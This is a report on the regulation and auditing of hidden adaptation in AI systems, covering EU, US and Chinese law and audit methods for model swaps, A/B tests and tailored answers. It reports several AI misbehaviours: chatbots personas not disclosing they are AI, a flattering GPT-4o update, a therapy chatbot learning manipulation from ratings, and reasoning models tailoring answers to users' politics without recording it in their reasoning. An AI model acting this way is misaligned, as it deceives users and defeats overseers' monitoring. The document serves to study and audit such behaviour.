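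The notice covers only the system's "artificial, non-human nature". If OpenAI tells a user that ChatGPT is an AI, that notice remains true when OpenAI replaces GPT-4o with another model, when the assistant draws on a memory the user has forgotten, or when the user is in an A/B test. The Commission mentions advanced personalization only as a feature that can affect whether it is obvious that a person is talking to a machine.

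The rule will still change some of the behavior described above, because providers must make sure that a system discloses that it is AI whenever someone asks. In experiments by Gausen and colleagues, models playing a 20-year-old called Jane often did not disclose this, and a provider that sold such a product in the EU today would be breaking the law. Programming assistants offered only to professional developers are exempt because their users already know what they are using. Recommender systems are also exempt because, in the Commission's view, they do not interact with people directly.

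The Act does not exempt ordinary product tests. People in an A/B test of a chatbot must get the same basic notice as everyone else, but the company need not mention the test. The Act does, however, exempt systems that researchers develop and use solely for science. The Commission's example is a study on whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. A covert experiment like the one on r/changemyview might therefore fall outside Article 50, although data protection law and research ethics would still apply.

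A separate part of Article 50 requires organizations that use emotion recognition to tell people that the system is operating, but they don't have to say why. The Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, meaning data about the body or physical behavior. The headset chatbot that read people's heartbeats and pupils would probably be covered if a company sold it. The definition excludes chatbots that guess a user's mood from typed words, which is how most assistants would do it.

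### The ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 forbids certain practices outright, whether or not the company discloses them. It binds both providers and the organizations that use their systems, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* split the main ban on manipulation into four conditions, all of which must hold:

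1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These aim to distort people's behavior materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The distorted behavior causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission says the ban can apply to manipulative techniques that a model learned by itself, even if no human intended them, although the word "purposefully" seems to exempt them. It notes that a system can pick up such techniques because they earn good ratings in training on human feedback. Williams and colleagues found almost exactly this behavior in their therapy chatbot. The Commission gives a similar example of a well-being chatbot that talks some users into extreme exercise without rest or water.

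OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update is a harder case. Whether it meets the second condition depends on whether flattery learned from ratings is a manipulative technique or "incidental" manipulation, which is allowed if the provider took appropriate measures against likely significant harm. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before launch, which counts against it, but it had tested for other dangers and withdrew the update within days.

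The third condition would normally depend on how the average person in the affected group would react, and most people could probably resist the flattery. But the Commission lets authorities look at specific individuals when manipulation is personalized or affects vulnerable groups, so the effect on a user prone to delusions might meet the condition. A hospitalization would surely count as significant harm under the fourth condition, though a regulator would have to show a plausible link to the update. A regulator and OpenAI could each make a serious case.

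Most adaptive persuasion would fall outside Article 5 because it does no significant harm to any one person. The Commission considers severity, duration, the number of people affected and their vulnerability, but it says the effect on individuals must be significant in each case. Suppose the travel assistant's hidden preference for partner hotels costs a million users €15 each. Together they lose €15 million, but nobody loses enough for Article 5 to apply. The Commission also says authorities should read the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

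A second ban protects people whose age, disability or specific social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. It also requires significant harm, but not proof that the system impaired an informed decision. The Commission applies it to a game that analyzes each child's behavior and creates personalized, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. The ban would cover an extreme form of difficulty adjustment meant to keep people playing, but not an ordinary game that gets easier after a defeat. Loneliness is not on the list of vulnerabilities, so a companion app that singles out lonely adults would be banned only if it met the four conditions of the first ban.

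### Platform rules and chatbots

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to regulating adaptation itself, but mainly for social platforms and marketplaces. Article 25 forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. Article 27 requires them to explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems, along with any options for changing them. Under Article 38, very large platforms and search engines must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling.

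Article 27 requires only a general notice, from which a TikTok user would learn that watch time affects her feed, but not that she is in a tenth of accounts whose feeds use a different formula. Other articles would be more useful against a safety holdback in the EU, because they require very large platforms to assess risks to minors and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. A platform that had identified clusters of sad videos as such a risk would struggle to justify withholding the remedy from a tenth of teenagers for a year.

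Articles 25 and 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act probably don't cover a standalone assistant such as ChatGPT. They apply to online platforms, which store information that users provide and disseminate it to the public at their request, and a private answer to one person isn't public. The articles are more likely to cover a chatbot that replies publicly on a social network. Article 25 also excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers, and lawyers disagree about how much that leaves for it to cover.

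ChatGPT's search feature is a stronger candidate for regulation as a search engine. OpenAI reported that the feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU for the six months to September 2025, well above the 45 million at which the Commission can designate a search engine as very large. Designation would require OpenAI to assess and reduce risks. It is less clear whether it would also give users the right to a version that isn't based on profiling. Article 38 plainly covers search engines that use recommender systems, but the law defines a recommender system as something "used by an online platform". It is also unclear whether the duties would apply to the whole assistant or only to answers that draw on a web search.

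### Personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to adaptation by regulating the personal data in the user model. It binds any organization that decides how and why to process the personal data of people in the EU, including many companies based elsewhere. It defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as health, interests or behavior. A note that a pupil "struggles with fractions" easily fits this definition.

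Companies must tell people what they use personal data for, normally when they collect it. They must also tell people before using the data for a new purpose. The required notice is general, and companies often try to cover both memory and A/B tests with the phrase "to personalize and improve our services". Regulators can object that such wording is too vague.

Article 22 is stronger, but it applies to fewer cases. It gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company that relies on one of the exceptions must usually offer human review, and it must explain the logic involved. The right covers an automated loan refusal but not a shortened recipe. The medicines assistant that leaves out rare side effects is a debatable case. The omission could seriously affect the woman, but the assistant's maker would argue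 that it gave her information and made no decision.

The right of access may be the most useful part of the GDPR for someone who suspects adaptation. It covers the data a person provided and the company's inferences about her. A record that her account was in a holdback group is also information about her, so she could reasonably ask for it. The company normally has a month to answer and may withhold some details to protect trade secrets. But an access request won't reveal behavior that a model learned from other users and stores only in its weights.

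### European consumer law

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids traders from misleading consumers, including by omitting information the average consumer needs to make an informed decision about a purchase or contract. The Commission notes that the Directive still applies alongside Article 50. It does not require significant harm. According to the Commission's guidelines on Article 5, a practice need only be likely to affect the average consumer's decision. A subscriber who pays for a named model and is given another without being told has a good argument that the company omitted material information.

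Another directive, on digital content and services, deserves more attention in these disputes. It covers paid services and many that consumers get in exchange for only their personal data. The service must match its description. The trader may change it beyond what is needed to keep it working as agreed only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it, and the trader clearly informs the consumer. If the change makes the service noticeably worse, the trader must tell the consumer in advance, and the consumer can usually cancel.

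Silently weakening a consumer's assistant would be hard to reconcile with the directive. A company could reply that the filter was part of the service from the start, so nothing changed. That argument is stronger for a limit in place at sign-up than for a router that starts overriding people's choices mid-subscription. The directive protects only consumers, so the laboratories affected by Claude Fable 5's hidden limits, which were business customers, would have had to rely on their contracts.

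The clearest disclosure duties concern money. Traders in the EU must tell consumers before an online purchase if they have personalized the price by automated decision-making. They must also disclose paid promotion. Camargo calls a hidden version of it "Probability Placement", in which an operator makes an assistant more likely to mention a preferred company, describe it favorably or bring up its competitors' faults. If the company has paid for this, consumer law almost certainly requires disclosure, even if nothing in the answer looks like an advertisement. The law is less clear about what an operator must disclose when it favors its own products.

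The planned Digital Fairness Act could close some of these gaps. The Commission's preparatory work covered deceptive and addictive design as well as unfair personalization, and its work program scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. A proposal still needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments, so as of December 2026 it creates no legal duties.

### A silently substituted model under US law

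The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive practices that covers most American businesses. The ban doesn't separately require companies to disclose adaptation, so the FTC can act against a company for not disclosing it only if the silence misleads people or causes serious harm. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect what they choose or do.

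Consider a subscriber who selected GPT-4o in September 2025 and received a reply from a stricter model.

OpenAI made a claim in the menu about which model would answer, and no notice under the reply corrected it. OpenAI had announced the routing in a blog post that month, but the FTC generally doesn't let a company cure a misleading claim with a disclosure that consumers are unlikely to see. The same applies to naming the active model only when a user asks.

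She was also acting reasonably. OpenAI could argue that people expect an AI service to make constant adjustments behind the scenes. That argument is convincing for a setting called "automatic", but much less so when the user has picked one model by name.

The claim was probably material too. The FTC presumes that express claims matter to consumers, and here paying customers had complained loudly about losing the model they had chosen.

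On the public facts, the silent switch looks deceptive. OpenAI's wish to protect people in distress would not be a defense, because the deception test doesn't weigh benefits against harms. A visible label would have removed most of the problem.

If the company sells only "an assistant" and names no model, switching models doesn't contradict any claim it has made. The FTC has treated pure silence as generally not deceptive since a 1984 case about tractors whose fuel caps could erupt, though it found the manufacturer's silence in that case unfair. Most A/B tests and memory features would likewise not count as deceptive.

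The law treats a half-truth differently from silence. At launch, Anthropic promised to tell Fable 5 users about certain safeguards but hid others, so the promise could count as a half-truth. The FTC could argue that it misled people about Fable's limits in general. Anthropic could answer that the promise was accurate and that the AI developers affected were unusually likely to read system cards.

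Under the separate test for unfairness, a practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Secrecy makes it easy to prove that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid the injury, since nobody can avoid an experiment they don't know about. For TikTok's holdback group, the FTC would still need evidence of injury. It could then argue that a group one-hundredth the size would have produced most of the benefit.

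U.S. penalties are weaker than Europe's. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this general ban, and in 2021 the Supreme Court removed the agency's main way of getting refunds for consumers. State attorneys general can enforce similar state laws, often with stronger remedies. Florida used its own law to sue OpenAI in June 2026 over how the company promoted ChatGPT's medical abilities, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature.

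### New York's notice on prices

Since November 2025, New York has required businesses that use an algorithm and a consumer's personal data to set that consumer's price to display this sentence near the price, in capital letters: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." The law exempts some businesses, including insurers, and some uses of location data to calculate taxi and ride-hailing fares. The attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation, so a shop that showed 10,000 of these prices without the notice could owe up to $10 million if a court counted each one as a violation.

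The National Retail Federation sued before the law took effect. It argued that the state was forcing shops to deliver an alarming and misleading message, since an algorithm may use personal data to give loyal customers a discount. Federal judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case in October 2025, accepting that the state may require a factual, uncontroversial statement to inform consumers, even if businesses dislike how it sounds. The ruling matters for AI assistants because their makers would probably raise the same free-speech objection to a compulsory label.

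The notice appears in time for a shopper to open a private browser window or try another shop. But the shopper can't tell from it which data the algorithm used or whether the price went up or down. The law also seems not to cover prices that depend only on random assignment, since that uses no personal data, so a shop could test higher prices on a random tenth of its customers without showing the notice.

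New York's disclosure rule for personalized prices is hard to transfer to chatbots. An assistant with a memory feature would have to put "This answer was shaped by your personal data" under almost every reply, and people would soon stop reading it. The New York rule avoids this problem because a price is one number at an identifiable moment, and anyone can see why it matters that others pay less. The closest equivalents in a chat are an answer from a model other than the one selected, a recommendation that earns commission, and a deliberately shortened warning. Legislators could require labels for these few events without defining every kind of adaptation.

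### The chatbot laws of 2026

American states have instead concentrated on companionship and self-harm. JCOTS counts around 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, and governors had signed 16 of them by the end of July. Most proposals require operators to remind users regularly that the chatbot isn't human and to direct people in crisis to help. They also prohibit operators from letting the chatbot pose as a licensed medical professional. Attorneys general usually enforce the rules.

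The protections for minors come closest to regulating adaptation. Many of the bills limit manipulative design and unpredictable rewards, which would restrict some of what a system might learn from children's reactions. The bills do not commonly require disclosure of personalization, tests or model switches. Many also exempt customer service bots and video game characters, and critics of California's law worry that its long list of exemptions may cover mainstream chatbots too.

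JCOTS has recommended a more ambitious approach for Virginia, but it is not law. The proposal includes a default version with limited sycophancy and settings that let users adjust other design features. Users would then have to ask for flattery, so it would no longer be a hidden adaptation.

Congress had not passed a chatbot law by August 2026. The House had approved the KIDS Act, which would require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human and would let minors opt out of personalized recommendations on platforms. Another bill, the SAFE BOTs Act, would stop states from passing laws on matters it covers. The White House had also issued an executive order discouraging burdensome state AI laws, but it exempted child safety. That exemption helps explain why so many states wrote laws about minors.

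### The bill on behavioral experiments

In 2019, US Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced the DETOUR Act, which would have barred online services with more than 100 million users from dividing users into groups for behavioral or psychological experiments without each person's informed consent. Accepting the terms of service would not have counted, because the bill ruled out consent through a general contract. Neither this bill nor its later versions became law.

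The bill would also have required services to tell users at least every 90 days about experiments meant to increase engagement or sales, and to publish that information. An independent review board would have had to approve behavioral research. These requirements, unlike the Common Rule's, did not depend on federal funding. Facebook's mood experiment and TikTok's holdback group would both have needed consent, assuming that a test of daily use counts as behavioral research, which is a natural reading.

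The consent requirement was too broad. Almost every A/B test studies behavior, even a test of two button colors, so a literal reading would have led to endless consent requests or far fewer tests. A company could still have imposed an untested change on everyone without asking, the inconsistency Meyer criticized. The size threshold would also have excluded smaller services such as Chai and Koko, whose users were arguably more vulnerable than Facebook's. The 90-day report was a better idea because it would have worked much like a public register and required little attention from users.

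Under the EU's AI Act, companies that test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before launch must generally get informed consent from the people involved. This rule doesn't cover an A/B test on a chatbot that is already on sale, however many people the test affects.

### China's rules on recommendation algorithms

China regulates personalization more directly than either the EU or the United States. Its provisions on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, apply to companies that use recommendation algorithms to provide online information services in mainland China. Companies must tell users conspicuously that they use these algorithms and publish the algorithms' basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms. They must let users switch the recommendations off or choose a version that isn't based on their personal characteristics. They must also let users select or delete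 the tags that describe those characteristics, a control similar to the editable panel in TalkTuner.

The provisions forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, as well as unreasonable differences in price based on people's habits. Their definition of recommendation technology includes algorithms that generate content, so they plausibly apply to chatbots. It is less clear whether a free-text memory counts as a tag, or whether an assistant has to offer an unpersonalized version of a conversation. The provisions also require only a general notice.

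The rules also serve the state's interests. They require companies to promote "mainstream values" and to register with the authorities any algorithm that could influence public opinion. Officials who can inspect how a system adapts can also direct it, and the rules do not require them to tell users when they do.

### Which rules reach which adaptation

The table shows the most relevant rules for services offered to the public. "Gap" means no rule clearly requires users to be told, and "disputed" means the rule's text supports more than one reading.

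| Form of adaptation | European Union | United States | China | Gaps and disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty adjustment in games | Ban on exploiting children, if the harm is significant | Deception, if the publisher makes a false claim | Ban on inducing addiction may apply | Gap for ordinary adjustment |
| Personalization from memory or a profile | General notice and right of access | New York's notice, for prices only | General notice, off switch, control of tags | Gap for notice beside an answer. Disputed whether chat memories are tags |
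| A/B tests and holdback groups | General notice of purpose, risk duties for very large platforms | Unfairness, if the injury is substantial | No rule aimed at tests | Gap for most tests. Disputed how far platform duties reach chatbots |
| Adaptive persuasion | Ban on manipulation, if the harm is significant | Deception, some state limits for minors | Ban on inducing excessive spending | Gap for small harms to many people |
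| Paid promotion inside answers | Disclosure required | Disclosure required | Disclosure required | Disputed when operators favor their own products |
| Behavior learned from reactions | Ban on manipulation, even without intent | Unfairness, if the injury is substantial | Ban on inducing addiction | Gap for a duty to look for affected users. Disputed when flattery is "incidental" |
| Silent model switching | Consumer law on omissions and changes to a service | Deception, if the user chose a named model | No specific notice | Disputed if the product names no model |
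| Hidden weakening | The same consumer law | Deception, if the company's claims imply full ability | No specific notice | Gap for business customers in the EU. Disputed whether a system card is enough |

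## How adaptation can be audited

Regulators can enforce few of these rules unless somebody can show that an adaptation happened. Suppose an auditor uses two accounts to ask the tutoring app how to add 1/3 and 1/4, and gets a full solution on one and a hint on the other. The cause could be the user model, an A/B test, a change made to the app's answering rule between the two questions, or chance.

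The auditor therefore has to keep the question fixed, vary one thing at a time and ask often enough for chance to even out. Suppose an assistant gives a certain kind of answer with probability *p*₁ to one group and *p*₂ to another. At the usual 95% confidence level, an 80% chance of detecting the difference takes about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

answers from each group. Telling a 50% rate from a 60% rate takes about 385 answers per group, and telling 50% from 55% takes about 1,560. In the tutoring app, labeled pupils got full solutions 90% of the time and the others 20%, so ten answers per group would be enough.

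### Matched accounts

A sock-puppet audit uses accounts that the auditor creates to be alike except in one respect. The idea predates the internet. Researchers studying discrimination have sent pairs of buyers who differed in race or sex to bargain for the same model of car and compared the prices the buyers got.

Much of the work in an online audit is keeping other conditions equal across accounts. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), researchers gave each account American language and time zone settings and a fixed residential internet address in the United States, and kept it logged in as long as possible. A language model classified each video's topic and stance so that every account reacted to videos by a consistent rule.

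*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes puppets run entirely by a language model. A prompt gives each puppet a gender, age, city, race, education and one of nine political types defined by the Pew Research Center. This makes large, varied samples easy to create. But a puppet playing a conservative retiree will click on different things from one playing a liberal student, so the audit measures the platform's response to a whole pattern of behavior, including behavior based on the language model's stereotypes about retirees.

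Assistants allow a stricter comparison because researchers can ask every account the same final question. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) compared three new ChatGPT accounts. Two had memory on, and the researchers gave one the views of a Republican voter and the other the views of a Democrat. The third had memory off for comparison. They asked each question in a new chat, so that earlier conversations could influence the answer only through what ChatGPT had stored.

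One account per persona is too few, however. If OpenAI had put the two accounts in different arms of an A/B test, that alone could make their answers differ. Two accounts have a 50% chance of landing in different arms of one evenly split test, and a 99.9% chance of being in different arms of at least one of ten such independent tests. Asking each account more questions doesn't help, because it stays in the same arms.

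Auditors can solve this by using many accounts per persona, so that differences between accounts balance out across personas. They then need more than 385 answers per persona, because answers from the same account resemble one another. If stable differences between accounts with the same persona explain 5% of the variation in answers, and each account answers ten times, the auditor needs 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 times as many answers, or 56 accounts per persona.

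A sock-puppet audit that finds no adaptation is weak evidence that none occurs. A puppet with a few planted messages gives an assistant much less information to adapt to than a person who has confided in it for two years. Platforms may also recognize fake accounts and treat them differently, and many ban them in their terms of service.

### Tests of which model answered

Other methods ignore the user and test whether two sets of answers come from the same model. Most of them work through an API, where a customer can send thousands of identical requests. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared models that companies sell access to with the original weights published by the developer. In their main experiments they used 25 prompts, each asking for the continuation of a Wikipedia passage, and collected about ten continuations per prompt from each source. They then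 counted the positions at which two continuations had the same token (a word or piece of a word) and calculated

*D* = *S*(provider, provider) + *S*(original, original) − 2 · *S*(provider, original)

where *S* is the average similarity of two continuations of the same prompt from the sources in brackets. If both sources run the same model, *D* is close to zero. The test flags a provider if its *D* is larger than 95% of the values that honest comparisons produce.

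"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" describes a statistical test that compares a deployed model's outputs with those of the original model. In simulations, the test caught altered models 77.4% of the time in the median case. The alterations included watermarking and quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. In the summer of 2024, the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models, when chance alone would have produced one or two.

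A flag doesn't prove that a provider cheated, because honest providers run the same model with different software and settings. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that copies of one model could look quite different even at a reputable provider. It also found that the test caught quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time.

A provider that swaps models for only some requests is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026), a test from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual answers that the advertised model would have been unlikely to write. The auditor runs that model on her own computer and scores each answer by how surprising its tokens are, compared with what the model itself would expect:

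*z* = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the test first adjusts one parameter until the scores center on zero. It then counts the answers with *z* above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution exactly, 200 answers from a legitimate configuration would include such a score in about one audit in four. The real threshold is higher because the researchers set it using many legitimate configurations.

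The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% across 26 honest services. When a provider answered 10% of 200 requests with a different model, the test detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, never detected a 10% swap in the main comparison after the researchers adjusted them to tolerate the same honest variation.

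With ordinary user settings, however, the new test never detected a 10% swap to the previous release of the same model when that release ran on its developer's own platform. Even at 25%, it detected only 7% of such swaps. It also requires the weights of the advertised model, so it can't be used on ChatGPT or Claude.

Outsiders can audit a closed model by comparing a service's current behavior with its past behavior. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour for over four months and recorded the probabilities that each model assigned to possible first tokens of its reply. Small changes to a model shift these probabilities slightly. A year of hourly checks costs about $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices.

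The auditors found 37 suspected changes. Two providers did not answer their questions, and two others said they could not share details. Without confirmation, nobody knows how many of the 37 were false alarms. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. It requires probabilities that only 23% of the services the auditors could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned.

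Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) later detected changes to a model from its text output alone, in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They searched for prompts on which a model's two most probable first words are almost exactly tied. At the lowest randomness setting, the model still alternates between the two words on these prompts, but after even a slight change to the model, it usually produces the same word every time.

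The daily check used five prompts, with three answers to each. An unchanged model that is equally likely to give either of two answers will give three identical ones a quarter of the time, so relying on one prompt would cause frequent false alarms. All five prompts would each get three identical answers only about once in a thousand checks. The researchers also counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. They found eight changes among 53 services in 23 days, and a public changelog directly confirmed one of them.

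These methods can show when a model's behavior changed, but someone who monitors a single account can't tell whether the change reached everyone or only her test group. Running the same check from many accounts would help, because a test or gradual rollout would show up as a change in some accounts but not others.

### Experiments visible in a web page

Some websites have revealed their A/B tests to anyone who read their code. Customers of Optimizely's testing software used to embed a script listing each experiment, its versions and the users it targeted. In *A Peek at A/B Testing in the Wild*, Reisman searched data from a January 2016 crawl of the 100,000 most popular sites and found 3,306 that used Optimizely, with about 51,471 experiments.

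The scripts also showed how sites classified their visitors. A fitness company labeled a list of internet addresses "Spending more than $1000", and a software vendor grouped visitors from eight countries as likely to pay. News sites tested headlines with different slants. Jiang, Martin and Wilson used the same approach in *Who's the Guinea Pig?* (2019) to study 575 websites, and raised ethical concerns about tests involving political content, prices and advertising.

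Reading the code requires no statistics, but it can miscount experiments. Some of the "experiments" Reisman found were bug fixes delivered through the testing tool, so his total overstates the number of real tests. But his crawl covered only homepages, and the method misses any test that runs on the company's own servers. A company that runs an assistant can choose a user's model and system prompt on its servers, so the page's code may contain no trace of the choice.

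### Chats donated by users

Users have real histories, which puppets lack, and can donate them to researchers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* relied on such donations because outsiders have no other good way to learn what ChatGPT has stored about people. European users could also donate companies' replies to their access requests, which might reveal which experimental arms those users were in. However, volunteers differ from other users, and a donated chat doesn't show what the assistant would have told someone else.

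*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) describes a way around this last problem. Researchers asked people to paste the same 13 questions into their own ChatGPT accounts and invited them to share their stored memories and custom instructions. The answers then differ only because of chance, the date, and whatever ChatGPT does differently for each account.

Auditors can separate chance from other causes of differing answers by having each person ask the same question twice, in separate chats. Suppose an assistant says yes to half its users 90% of the time and to the other half 10% of the time. If everyone asks once, half the answers are yes, just as they would be if the assistant answered everyone at random. If everyone asks twice, the same person's two answers match 82% of the time, while answers to two different people match only 50% of the time. About 20 users would be enough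 to detect this difference. The assistant must not store the first chat in memory, or it may repeat its earlier answer.

### Why narrow changes escape random probing

All these tests work poorly when a change affects few cases. If a share *f* of cases is affected, the number of random cases that gives a 95% chance of including at least one is

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *f*)

For a group like TikTok's, which covered 10% of accounts, that means 29 accounts. For limits on 0.03% of requests, the share Anthropic expected for Fable 5, it means 9,985 requests. An auditor can include an affected case without recognizing it. If a hidden limit lowers a model's success rate from 60% to 50% on the requests it affects, an auditor who sends random requests sees only a small fall in the average.

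| Share of requests affected | Random requests for a 95% chance of including one | Answers per group to detect the fall in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 385 |
| 10% | 29 | About 38,000 |
| 1% | 299 | About 3.8 million |
| 0.03% | 9,985 | About 4.2 billion |

An auditor can do better when the change is tied to the account, because she can question the AI repeatedly from the same account. She needs 385 answers on each of 29 accounts, or about 11,000 in total. One or two normal accounts will look unusual by chance, but she can retest them.

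The same method fails for rare requests. Sending each of the 9,985 requests 385 times would take 3.8 million answers. At the usual confidence level, it would wrongly flag about 500 requests, along with the two or three that were affected.

An auditor who knows which topic triggers the limit can do better by sending only requests on that topic, in which case 385 answers per group are enough (first row of the table). She still needs a comparison, such as a version of the model without the limit. A general notice is therefore useful even if ordinary users never read it, because auditors can use it to decide where to look. Without a notice, the people affected by a narrow change will probably be the first to find it.

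### Reasoning text as evidence

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If an assistant tailors its advice to a user's politics, an auditor might hope to find this stated in the reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models…* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested how often such statements appear.

Researchers gave 15 models with public weights a series of questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each of the 5,000 main test cases included a clue to the user's outlook, either a plain summary or raw material such as emails or browsing history. The clue appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result, as it would if an assistant had looked up the user's files. Another model then judged whether the answer followed the user's outlook and whether the tested model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor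 the answer.

Answers followed the clue in 43% to 58% of cases, depending on how the clue was given. If *c* is that share and *v* is the share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision to follow the clue, then *c*(1 − *v*) of all answers are tailored without a record. For example, if *c* is 50% and *v* is 60%, one answer in five is tailored without a record.

All 15 models recorded the decision to tailor their answers less often when they had to infer the user's outlook or when the clue came from a tool. Unrecorded tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points more common with tool results than with user messages. This makes it harder to audit assistants that search old chats or a mailbox, because they get their information through tools. In these cases the reasoning is least informative, and the user is also least likely to know what the assistant has read.

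Telling the models to attribute every piece of information to its source narrowed the gap between the two routes in seven models. In four of those, the gap narrowed mainly because unrecorded tailoring based on clues in the user's message increased.

Gema and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Luna read whole transcripts and score how much each answer was tailored. It scored a tailored transcript higher than an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Including the audited model's reasoning raised this rate by less than two percentage points when the clues were in the user's message, and did not detectably raise it when they came from tools. A decision to adapt that is recorded in the reasoning is therefore useful evidence of adaptation, but an auditor can conclude little from its absence. Outside auditors may also be unable to read the full reasoning, since companies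 often show users only a summary.

### Where a slant comes from

Even an auditor who has proved that a travel assistant favors one hotel chain may be unable to find out why. Camargo proves that an auditor can't tell from outputs alone whether a slant comes from the model or from software that adjusts its answers.

The proof builds on his formula for an adjusting layer, which adds a score *s* to each candidate word. Let *P* be the model's own probabilities and *Q* any other set of probabilities that uses only words the model might have chosen. If the operator sets

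*s*(*w*) = (1/*λ*) · log[*Q*(*w*) / *P*(*w*)]

the adjusted system produces exactly *Q*. For example, one company's model recommends hotels A and B equally often, and a hidden layer triples the weight of A. Users then get A 75% of the time. Another company has trained its model to recommend A 75% of the time and adds no layer. Both systems give every answer with the same probability, so even a billion answers couldn't tell them apart. The same ambiguity arises with system prompts, retrieved documents and steering vectors.

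Sock-puppet audits can show that an assistant treats two kinds of user differently, but not whether the difference comes from training or from a scoring rule. The company may not know about a difference that comes from training, and may need months to remove it. If the cause is a scoring rule, somebody wrote it and can delete it immediately. A regulator deciding on a penalty would want to know which it is. To find out, an auditor needs access to the company's records or a copy of the model that she can run without the surrounding software.

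### Records inside the company

A company's experiment log lists its tests, with their dates and metrics, and its assignment records show which accounts were in each arm. Together, these records remove most of the statistical difficulty. If an auditor knows which 10% of accounts a change affected, comparing them directly with the rest needs 385 answers per group instead of 38,000.

Results by subgroup can show whether an overall gain comes from a few users, such as those most open to flattery. Router decisions show which requests the software diverted or limited, and why. An auditor who read 97 randomly chosen flagged requests could estimate the share of false alarms to within about ten percentage points, even if the filter affected only 0.03% of traffic.

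Records do not capture every adaptation. If a model has learned to treat gullible users differently, no log entry will record this, because nobody assigned those users to a separate group or version. Logs also contain sensitive information, and a company could give the auditor an incomplete set.

An auditor can check whether a company's records are complete by opening 29 accounts without telling the company and using them for a few months. She then asks for the records of those accounts. If the company keeps 10% of users in a holdback group, there is a 95% chance that at least one of her accounts is in it. If she saw the assistant switch models and the records don't mention it, the records are incomplete.

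### Who can demand the records

The strongest legal route to data for researchers is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers very large platforms and search engines. It lets qualified researchers, including those at nonprofits, obtain data that is publicly accessible on the platform, and it has a separate application process for internal data. A national regulator checks that applicants belong to a research organization, are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. If it approves the application, it orders the platform to provide access. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them, and the researchers must publish their results free of charge.

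The detailed rules for internal data took effect on October 29, 2025. Their examples of what researchers may request include data used to personalize recommendations and the results of A/B tests on new features before launch. A holdback group that continues after launch doesn't quite fit the A/B test example, but the list is not exhaustive. Platforms can ask the regulator to amend a request on the grounds that they don't have the data, or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. They will probably often make the security or trade secrets argument about experiment logs.

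The easier part of Article 40, access to public data, worked poorly at first. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it burdensome for researchers to get this data. That December it fined X €120 million for several violations, including obstructing such access. Companies that resist sharing public posts are unlikely to share their assignment records more readily.

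Article 40 also doesn't cover an AI assistant unless the Commission designates it, or a part of it, as a very large platform or search engine. The same limit applies to the Act's yearly independent audits. Where these audits apply, the company must give auditors access to all relevant data, so they could examine a test that withheld a safeguard from European teenagers.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems such as the tutoring app to log events automatically, and providers must normally keep the logs for at least six months, but the Act doesn't specifically require the logs to record which A/B test arm a user was in. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, lists harmful manipulation among the risks to assess and provides for outside evaluators. These evaluators mainly test models, but test arms and routers are part of the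 product built around a model. A promise to hire outside auditors will therefore do little to reveal adaptation unless it specifies which records they can see.

### A minimal audit record

A company could keep one record for each test, router or hidden limit, with these entries:

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Change | Start and end dates, purpose and main metric |
| Configuration | The model, system prompt, steering and filters, before and after |
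| Assignment | The rule and share of users, any exclusions, and each account's arm under a coded identifier |
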